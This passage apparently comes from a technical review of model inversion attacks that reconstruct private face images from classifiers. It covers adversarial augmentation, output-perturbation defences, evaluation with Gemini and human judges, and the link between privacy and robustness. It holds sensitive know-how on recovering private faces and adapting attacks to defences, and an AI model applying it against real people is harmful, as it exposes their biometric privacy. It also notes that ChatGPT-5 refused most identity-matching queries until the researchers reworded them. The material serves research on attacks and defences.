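| 1,000 | 0.2 | 96.6 | 19.9 | 97.5 | 28.6 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 79.3 | 29.9 | 67.7 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 80.2 | 30.1 | 69.3 | 27.8 |
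| 200 | 0.15 | 81.1 | 24.7 | 70.5 | 26.3 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 82.4 | 25.7 | 72.5 | 28.3 |

The best setting reaches 34.9% when the examples are made on the target and 33.3% when they are made on the surrogate. Averaged over all eight settings, the scores are 28.9% and 28.8%, so using the surrogate barely lowers the average score. The alterations made on the surrogate are about twice as large, but they don't have to be invisible. An attacker who has the surrogate could also use its gradients to find alterations directly, which would be quicker than trying random directions.

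The scores vary a lot for no obvious reason. With examples made on the target, a step size of 0.15 gives 24.7% and one of 0.2 gives 34.9%. Zhou's team reports only one score per setting, so some of this variation may be chance. It is still fairly certain that augmentation helps, since 15 of the 16 scores are above the 20.4% that the semantic loss reached by itself, but how much it helps is much less certain.

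Fooling the target more often doesn't reliably help either. When the examples came from the target, the setting that fooled it most often, 96.6% of the time, gave the worst attack accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) offers a possible explanation, that only some adversarial examples exploit features of the data. Those examples should stay effective after random changes like cropping, and a model trained on them with their new labels should do fairly well on ordinary test images. Long searches with many random steps may produce more examples that merely exploit the target's quirks. An attacker could test for this by cropping each example and discarding those that lose their new label.

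The extra computing time is small, and the attacker spends it only once. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, training the FaceScrub inversion network took 563 seconds with squared error alone and about 1,385 with the full method. Making the adversarial examples took another 332 seconds with 200 rounds and 692 with 500.

### Adversarially trained targets

A target model that resists adversarial examples should make the augmentation harder. Zhou's team tested this on MNIST with two targets trained on altered digits, each with a different limit on the size of the alterations. The team could still produce adversarial examples by making larger, plainly visible changes. Both targets kept a test accuracy of 99.7%. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent, scored by an ordinary classifier and by an adversarially trained one.

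| Limit in training | Attack | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Squared error only | 83.9 | 81.0 |
| 0.02 | Full method | 97.7 | 93.5 |
| 0.3 | Squared error only | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| 0.3 | Full method | 98.1 | 99.6 |

Mild adversarial training gave some protection compared with an undefended target. For example, reconstructions of a 1 looked like a 7. Strong adversarial training instead made the digits easier to reconstruct. Zhou's team suggests that a robust target is easier to imitate, which gives the attacker a better surrogate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain network uses no surrogate and still gained 9 to 14 points between the mild and strong settings.

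Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, had already found that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 classifiers easier to invert. They explain that most of an ordinary classifier's input space is filled with meaningless patterns that score highly for a class, and that adversarial training removes many of them. This explains the result for attacks that search over images, but an inversion network does not search. For inversion networks, it seems more likely that a robust classifier's scores depend more on the digit's visible shape and so reveal more of it.

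### Defences that alter the outputs

Defenders used adversarial examples against inversion networks before attackers added them to the training data. *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* (Wen, Yiu and Hui, 2021) adds a small noise vector to the classifier's output, chosen to make the reconstruction as wrong as possible while barely affecting the classifier's usefulness. Zhou and colleagues object that this noise targets an inversion network that is already trained. An attacker can largely adapt by collecting the noisy outputs and training a new network on them.

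Their own defence therefore targets the attacker's training. The provider trains its own inversion network and works out which weight changes would make it worse at reconstructing private photographs. It then alters each confidence vector slightly, without changing the top class, so that training on these vectors will push the weights of an attacker's network in that direction.

On FaceScrub, this defense cut the plain attack's accuracy from 32.3% to 5.1%, with no loss in the classifier's accuracy. Computing each alteration took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the prediction. The protection weakened when the attacker's network differed from the provider's. When the attacker's inversion network had six layers instead of five, attack accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 20.5%. On MNIST, an attack using a conditional diffusion model still reached 68.6% accuracy, down from 79.3%.

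These tests used attackers without the semantic loss or adversarial examples. The defence would probably make both less effective too, since the surrogate would be trained on the altered vectors and the augmented training pairs would contain them. But a network trained on a mixture of real and adversarial images follows different gradients from the provider's, and such a mismatch weakened the defence in the other tests.

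The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) describes another way to improve the training data, by changing the confidence vectors instead of the images. The attacker fine-tunes an auxiliary classifier until a discriminator can't tell its confidence vectors from real private ones, while training the inversion network on those vectors. This addresses the mismatch between the lower confidence scores for photographs of people outside the private data and the higher scores for private photographs. The attacker must already have private confidence vectors, whereas adversarial augmentation needs only public images.

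## Whether the reconstructions show the person or only satisfy the classifier

The adversarially augmented inversion network's scores depended heavily on which classifier was used to evaluate its reconstructions. This raises a more general doubt about whether high attack accuracy means that the reconstructions look like the victim.

Zhang and colleagues added the evaluation classifier to catch images that the target model accepts but that show nobody in particular. It can catch an image that exploits a quirk of the target model's parameters, but it may miss one that exploits something the two networks share. Both were trained on the same private photographs, and both assign every face one name from the same fixed list, even if the face belongs to nobody on it.

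### Two types of adversarial example

The familiar adversarial example is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless alter the classifier's answer. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, described the opposite case, in which the image changes so much that a person gives a different answer but the classifier does not:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad f_{oracle}(x') \neq f_{oracle}(x)$$

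Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image, $x'$ the altered image, and $f_{oracle}$ an ideal judge, in practice a person. Tang and colleagues call this a Type I example, after the statistical term for a false positive, and call the familiar kind Type II, after the term for a false negative.

A classifier can rely on different features than people do. If people separate two classes by features 1 and 2, and a classifier gets all its training examples right with features 1 and 3, then changing feature 3 produces a Type II example, where the classifier's answer changes but a person's doesn't. Changing feature 2 produces a Type I example, where a person's answer changes but the classifier's doesn't. Tang and colleagues also trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 0.8 from points on a sphere of radius 1. The points had 100 dimensions, but the network could use only 90. It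 made fewer than one error in 10,000, yet a point can move from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ten unused dimensions without changing the network's output.

Tang and colleagues searched an image generator's latent space by gradient descent and obtained faces that a recogniser still matched to the original person after large visible changes. Generative model inversion uses almost the same procedure but isn't designed to move away from the person's appearance.

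Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, point out that a reconstruction can be a Type I adversarial example by accident, meaning that the target model assigns it to the victim but a person does not. If the evaluation classifier also accepts such a reconstruction, attack accuracy counts it as a success, which they call a false positive.

This equivalence follows from the definitions, so it does not explain how such images arise. A stranger who resembles the victim would meet the definition too.

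### The transfer test

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained on the same data for the same task. Ho and colleagues tested whether failed reconstructions also fool other networks. They measured how often an evaluation classifier identified reconstructions as the victim when they did not show the victim. For comparison, they assigned each of the same number of random FFHQ faces a random name from the private data and measured how often the classifier predicted that name.

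| Attack | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted (%) | Random faces accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on ResNet-18, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04 | 0.94 |
| PPA on ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95 | 0.22 |
| PLG-MI on VGG16, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55 | 0.00 |

The failed reconstructions clearly transfer, but the comparison with chance is lenient. A random face paired with one of 530 names should match about 0.2% of the time by luck. The attack searches for the victim's features, so even a failed reconstruction may share the victim's sex, hair colour and face shape. A classifier that has to pick a name may then pick the victim's. A stricter control would use the real photographs of strangers that the target model scores highest for each person, which PLG-MI already collects. If the evaluation classifier gave those photographs the victim's name almost as often,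 coarse resemblance would explain much of the transfer. The test therefore shows that attack accuracy counts many failures as successes, but not how many of those failures contain adversarial features.

### Scoring with a multimodal model

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text. Each query shows one reconstruction beside four real photographs of the victim and asks whether they show the same person. The prompt tells the model to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Gemini did not learn the private classification task, so it should not make the same mistakes as the target model.

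On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini correctly classified 93.8% of pairs showing the same person and 95.6% of pairs showing different people. On CelebA the figures were 94.9% and 91.8%. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, after which it did about as well as Gemini. For PPA against ResNet-18, changing the reference photographs barely affected the score, and rewording the question changed it by about three points.

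Real photographs are an easier test than reconstructions, so Ho and colleagues also asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions. They kept the 215 on which at least three of the four agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.9% of those that people rejected. These percentages correspond to 62 images accepted by people and 94 by Gemini, so the new scores are more likely to overstate the attacks' success than to understate it. The 85 discarded images suggest that people often disagree about whether a reconstruction shows the victim.

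In another comparison, again with people as the reference, the evaluation classifier wrongly accepted 43.7% of failures and Gemini 15.1%. In tests that used Gemini as the reference, the classifier accepted 41% to 99% of the images Gemini rejected, and most of these rates were above 43.7%. There is strong evidence that the classifier inflates attack success, but the exact amount is uncertain.

### How the scores change

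Ho and colleagues rescored 27 combinations of attack, target model, defence and data, and the table shows a selection. The last two columns split the reconstructions by Gemini's answer and show the share of each group that the evaluation classifier accepted. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and target model | Private / public data | Attack accuracy | Gemini says yes | Classifier accepts, Gemini yes | Classifier accepts, Gemini no |
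|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 91.4 | 28.4 | 95 | 90 |
| PPA, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 86.8 | 30.3 | 91 | 85 |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 95.9 | 34.5 | 98 | 95 |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / painted faces | 72.5 | 1.6 | 91 | 72 |
| PPA, ResNeSt-101 | Stanford Dogs / AFHQ | 82.0 | 74.6 | 89 | 61 |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / CelebA | 98.7 | 73.7 | 98 | 99 |
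| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / FFHQ | 88.7 | 48.5 | 89 | 88 |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA / CelebA | 90.1 | 79.9 | 90 | 91 |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA / FFHQ | 63.1 | 55.3 | 64 | 62 |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / CelebA | 73.1 | 69.5 | 75 | 70 |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / FFHQ | 42.5 | 38.1 | 44 | 41 |

All 27 scores fall, and none reaches 80%. The drop is largest for the high-resolution attacks on faces, possibly because a sharp face has more detail that can differ from the victim's photographs than a face of 64 by 64 pixels does.

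The last two columns are more worrying than the drop. They differ by six points or less in all but two rows, so the evaluation classifier accepts faces that Gemini rejects almost as often as faces that Gemini accepts. Once an attack has optimised an image, the classifier's result is almost useless for predicting Gemini's. The gap is wider for dogs, where the test is for breed rather than individual identity.

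The choice of metric also changes how some target models rank. PPA's attack accuracy is 11.9 points lower against MaxViT than against ResNet-18, but its score is 1.8 points higher against MaxViT when Gemini judges the reconstructions.

### What remains of the refinements' gains

A refinement could still be worthwhile if the old score overstated every attack's success equally. LOMMA, which adds the logit loss and surrogate models to an existing attack, can be compared directly with KED-MI. The table gives each attack's score on CelebA classifiers in per cent and LOMMA's lead in percentage points. IR152 is the ResNet-152 face classifier.

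| Public data | Target model | Attack accuracy: LOMMA | KED-MI | Lead | Gemini: LOMMA | KED-MI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | IR152 | 90.4 | 79.3 | 11.1 | 79.8 | 66.7 | 13.1 |
| CelebA | FaceNet64 | 92.0 | 80.5 | 11.5 | 78.7 | 65.7 | 13.0 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 90.1 | 73.1 | 17.0 | 79.9 | 69.5 | 10.4 |
| FFHQ | IR152 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 25.5 | 44.9 | 37.7 | 7.3 |
| FFHQ | FaceNet64 | 72.1 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 46.3 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
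| FFHQ | VGG16 | 63.1 | 42.5 | 20.6 | 55.3 | 38.1 | 17.2 |

LOMMA leads in all six rows by either score, so it helps the attacker recover the person. When Gemini does the scoring, LOMMA's average lead hardly changes with CelebA as public data, from 13 points to 12, but falls from 21 points to 12 with FFHQ. Nguyen and colleagues had also found larger gains with FFHQ, a difference that disappears under Gemini's scoring. Three repeated runs changed the leads by at most about a point and a half. Ho and colleagues tested only the full method, so they can't separate the effects of the logit loss and the surrogates.

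PLG-MI, whose generator learns from labels that the target model assigns to strangers, does worse. Its attack accuracy against VGG16 is higher than LOMMA's by 8.6 points with CelebA and 25.6 with FFHQ. When evaluated with Gemini, it scores 6 to 7 points below LOMMA with either dataset, and its lead over KED-MI shrinks from 25.6 points to 4.2 with CelebA and from 46.2 to 10.4 with FFHQ. This is likely because PLG-MI's generator trains on the target model's gradients, so it can learn to add whatever the target model responds to before the search begins.

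Ho and colleagues also ran BREP-MI, the label-only attack, against a VGG16 trained on CelebA. Its attack accuracy was 80.9%, but its score in Gemini's evaluation was 72.9%, close to the 73.7% for white-box PLG-MI. The comparison is rough because they don't state which public data BREP-MI used.

The ranking of defences also reverses when Gemini replaces the evaluation classifier. Measured with the evaluation classifier, PPA's attack accuracy on a ResNet-101 was 84.7% with no defence, 34.2% with TL-DMI and 43.5% with RoLSS. Measured with Gemini, it was 28.7% with no defence, 25.1% with TL-DMI and 19.5% with RoLSS. TL-DMI therefore mostly reduced the share of failed reconstructions that the evaluation classifier accepts. Ho's team invented both defences, so it had no obvious reason to favour this result.

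The 27 combinations include no reinforcement-learning attack and no inversion network. Nobody in this literature has rescored RLB-MI, DBB-MI, PPO-MI or the adversarially augmented network with Gemini or with human judges. RLB-MI would probably score much lower, because Li and colleagues saw badly distorted faces that a classifier accepted with high confidence. Ho and colleagues also ran PPA only in its standard form, so comparisons between the Poincaré loss and other losses still depend on attack accuracy and feature distances.

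### Whether a human likeness is the right test

The harm from a reconstruction depends on whether a person or a machine will examine it. It has to look like a patient to identify them to a neighbour, but it only has to pass the face recognition check to unlock a phone.

*DiffMI* defends scoring by machine. Its attack aims to match a face template, and it measures the result on face recognisers that took no part in the search. A match there suggests that the picture could be used to impersonate the person on other systems, which *DiffMI* counts as a real breach because biometric features can't be changed like a password. These recognisers compare faces instead of choosing from the private list, which removes part of Ho and colleagues' objection, but they may still have blind spots in common.

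Another objection is that attack accuracy doesn't measure how well an attack recovers individual training photographs. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) measures this with a composite score called DDCS. Its method reached 96.7% attack accuracy against a VGG16 face classifier, but its coverage was 0.39, so only 39% of the real photographs had a reconstruction nearby. An attack can therefore put nearly every reconstruction in the right class and still miss most of the variety in the private data. Earlier attacks scored lower on DDCS than their attack accuracy would suggest.

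### An evaluator trained to resist adversarial examples

Smith and colleagues adversarially trained a second Inception-v3 evaluation classifier, which should make it rely more on features that people can see. On real FaceScrub photographs, the ordinary evaluator is right 96.9% of the time and the robust one 93.3%. Smith and colleagues then scored the same saved PPA images with both.

The table covers ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. The last column is the FaceNet distance to the closest private photograph of the person.

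| Training of the target model | Ordinary evaluator (%) | Robust evaluator (%) | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 46.3 | 0.806 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 49.4 | 0.832 |
| Mixup | 48.8 | 33.1 | 0.932 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 | 47.0 | 0.858 |
| MID | 39.1 | 21.9 | 0.950 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 13.1 | 1.088 |
| Adversarial training, mild | 67.6 | 93.4 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, strong | 43.0 | 90.1 | 0.849 |

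Smith and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the ordinary evaluator measures less than half as much leakage as the robust one. This seems to contradict Ho and colleagues, who found that the ordinary evaluator overestimates leakage.

The two findings mostly concern different target models. Ho and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and some defended ones, but none with adversarial training. For the undefended ResNet-152, the robust evaluator also lowers the score, from 82% to 46%, and Gemini lowered it from 87% to 30% in a similar test. In both papers the score rises when the evaluator and the target model rely on the same kind of feature. An ordinary evaluator counts an ordinary target's invisible features as evidence of identity and misses some of the visible structure that an adversarially trained target reveals.

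By the same reasoning, the 90.1% may be too high. An adversarially trained evaluator shares its training method with an adversarially trained target, so it may have the same blind spots. Tang and colleagues warned that a defence which removes the features people ignore can leave a classifier more exposed to Type I examples, because the classifier still lacks the features it failed to learn. Of the 13 classifiers Smith and colleagues tested, the strongly adversarially trained one had the seventh-highest leakage by the ordinary evaluator, the fourth-highest by FaceNet distance and the second-highest by the robust evaluator.

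Gemini or a panel of people could settle whether the reconstructions from the adversarially trained classifiers show the person by scoring them. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth, and use the gap between their scores to measure how much a reported score depends on the choice of evaluator. On CelebA, the gap is under seven points for every classifier except the two with adversarial training. For the one with stronger adversarial training, the score rose from 26.6% with one evaluator to 73.4% with the other.

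### Privacy and robustness

The robust evaluator is based on a theory about what model inversion recovers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer, divides the features a classifier uses into robust ones, which survive small alterations and tend to be visible, and non-robust ones, which predict the class but are invisible to people. An attacker can recover little from a classifier that relies on non-robust features, because it gives the generator few visible features to draw.

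This predicts that classifiers that are easier to fool will leak less. On FaceScrub, an undefended ResNet-152 kept 89.9% accuracy when pixels could change by up to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image. PPA recovered 88.2% of the people it was trained to recognize. A ResNet-152 defended with TL-DMI was almost as accurate on unaltered photographs, but the same changes reduced its accuracy to zero, and PPA recovered 19.0%.

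Torp and colleagues fitted this relation by regression:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{test} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected attack accuracy, $A_{test}$ is accuracy on unaltered test photographs, and the other three terms are accuracies after the strongest of four adversarial attacks, each limited to the pixel change in its subscript. They fitted the equation to 18 classifiers, some undefended and others defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. The fit was close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of about four percentage points. Test accuracy added almost nothing once robustness was in the equation. But with five coefficients and only 18 data points, a good fit could easily arise by chance.

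A direct experiment gives stronger support for the theory. Anti-adversarial training (AT-AT) alters an image slightly until the classifier assigns it to another person, then trains the classifier to give that person's name, the same relabelling that Ilyas and colleagues had used. The classifier also trains on ordinary photographs to stay accurate. Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks, five of them with AT-AT, which reduced PPA's accuracy from 84% to 6.5%. But AT-AT also makes classifiers fragile. In a later test, changes of one hundred-thousandth, far less than an image file can record, cut an AT-AT classifier's accuracy from 94% to 12%.

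Two experiments tested the older view that leakage comes from memorised photographs. In the first, a classifier trained on randomly shuffled names memorised more than 99% of them, yet the reconstructions were far from the private photographs. This is unsurprising, because a shuffled class contains many people and has no single face to recover. The second experiment is more informative. A mask deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training image, and PPA still scored 59.2%, against 63.4% on an ordinary classifier with similar test accuracy. About 1,100 pixels remained in each image, as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail. That is apparently enough for a classifier to learn a person's features, and the generator fills in the rest.

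### How far the relation extends

Torp and colleagues expected their relation to fail for defences that only disrupt the attacker's gradients, and it did. Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to 32 other classifiers, which used five gradient-disrupting or input-erasing methods, Mixup, or adversarial training at two strengths. The pseudo-$R^2$ fell to 0.317, with a typical error of 34 percentage points. Adversarially trained classifiers leaked much less than predicted, and NegLS and MIDRE seemed to protect privacy without making classifiers easier to fool.

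Smith and colleagues suspected that the measurements were at fault. They refitted the equation to 16 classifiers of the original kinds and used it to predict leakage from the same 32, measured in four ways. The adapted figures are the worst result from standard PPA and the two adapted attacks.

| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | Ordinary | 0.598 | 28.1 |
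| Adapted | Ordinary | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Standard PPA | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Adapted | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Each change improves the prediction, so part of the original failure came from weak attacks and an unsuitable evaluator. But the largest improvement, from 0.317 to 0.598, came from refitting alone. The new fit used the same two architectures as the 32 test classifiers, whereas the original used one of them and a smaller network. The robust evaluator may also improve the prediction for a circular reason, since it raises the scores of exactly the classifiers that the equation rates as robust.

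The coefficients are less stable than the overall fit. Torp and colleagues found that accuracy under the smallest pixel change was associated with more leakage, but its coefficient is negative in all four refitted equations. Test accuracy had no clear effect in the original, but a large positive one in both refits that use the ordinary evaluator. These accuracies tend to rise and fall together, and 16 classifiers are too few to separate their effects. An error of 16 points is also too large to show that a particular classifier is safe. The evidence supports a general tendency for robust classifiers to leak more, but it doesn't reliably show how much leakage increases with robustness.

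Peng and colleagues found that the generator passes on only the part of the gradient that lies along its manifold, which suggests a possible mechanism. Smith and colleagues found that mild adversarial training raised the share of the gradient's squared length that a generator can follow from about 2% to 18%, and plots of the resulting gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth.

### What this means for attacks built on adversarial examples

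Under the privacy-robustness theory, the alterations Zhou's team adds to the inversion network's training images are mostly non-robust features. A network that learns to reproduce them could satisfy more classifiers without producing a more recognisable face.

The face results are consistent with this interpretation. The adversarial examples raised both attack accuracy and pixel error, and the scores were highest when the surrogate and the evaluation classifier had the same architecture. These results don't show that the extra successes are false positives, since a sharper face in a slightly different pose would also raise the pixel error.

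The results on handwritten digits are more favourable to the attack. With adversarially trained target models, the full method beat the plain network even when an adversarially trained classifier scored the reconstructions. Fooling those targets required visible changes to the digits, which gave the inversion network visible features to learn from. If the theory is right, the method should recover the most real likeness from robust targets, which leak more anyway, and the least from ordinary face classifiers, whose adversarial examples look the same as the originals.

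An attacker who wants the images to resemble the person could try computing the semantic loss with an adversarially trained surrogate, since such a network responds more to visible structure. Zhou's team used adversarially trained networks only as targets and evaluators, so it is unclear whether such a surrogate would improve the faces or only produce images that satisfy robust classifiers.
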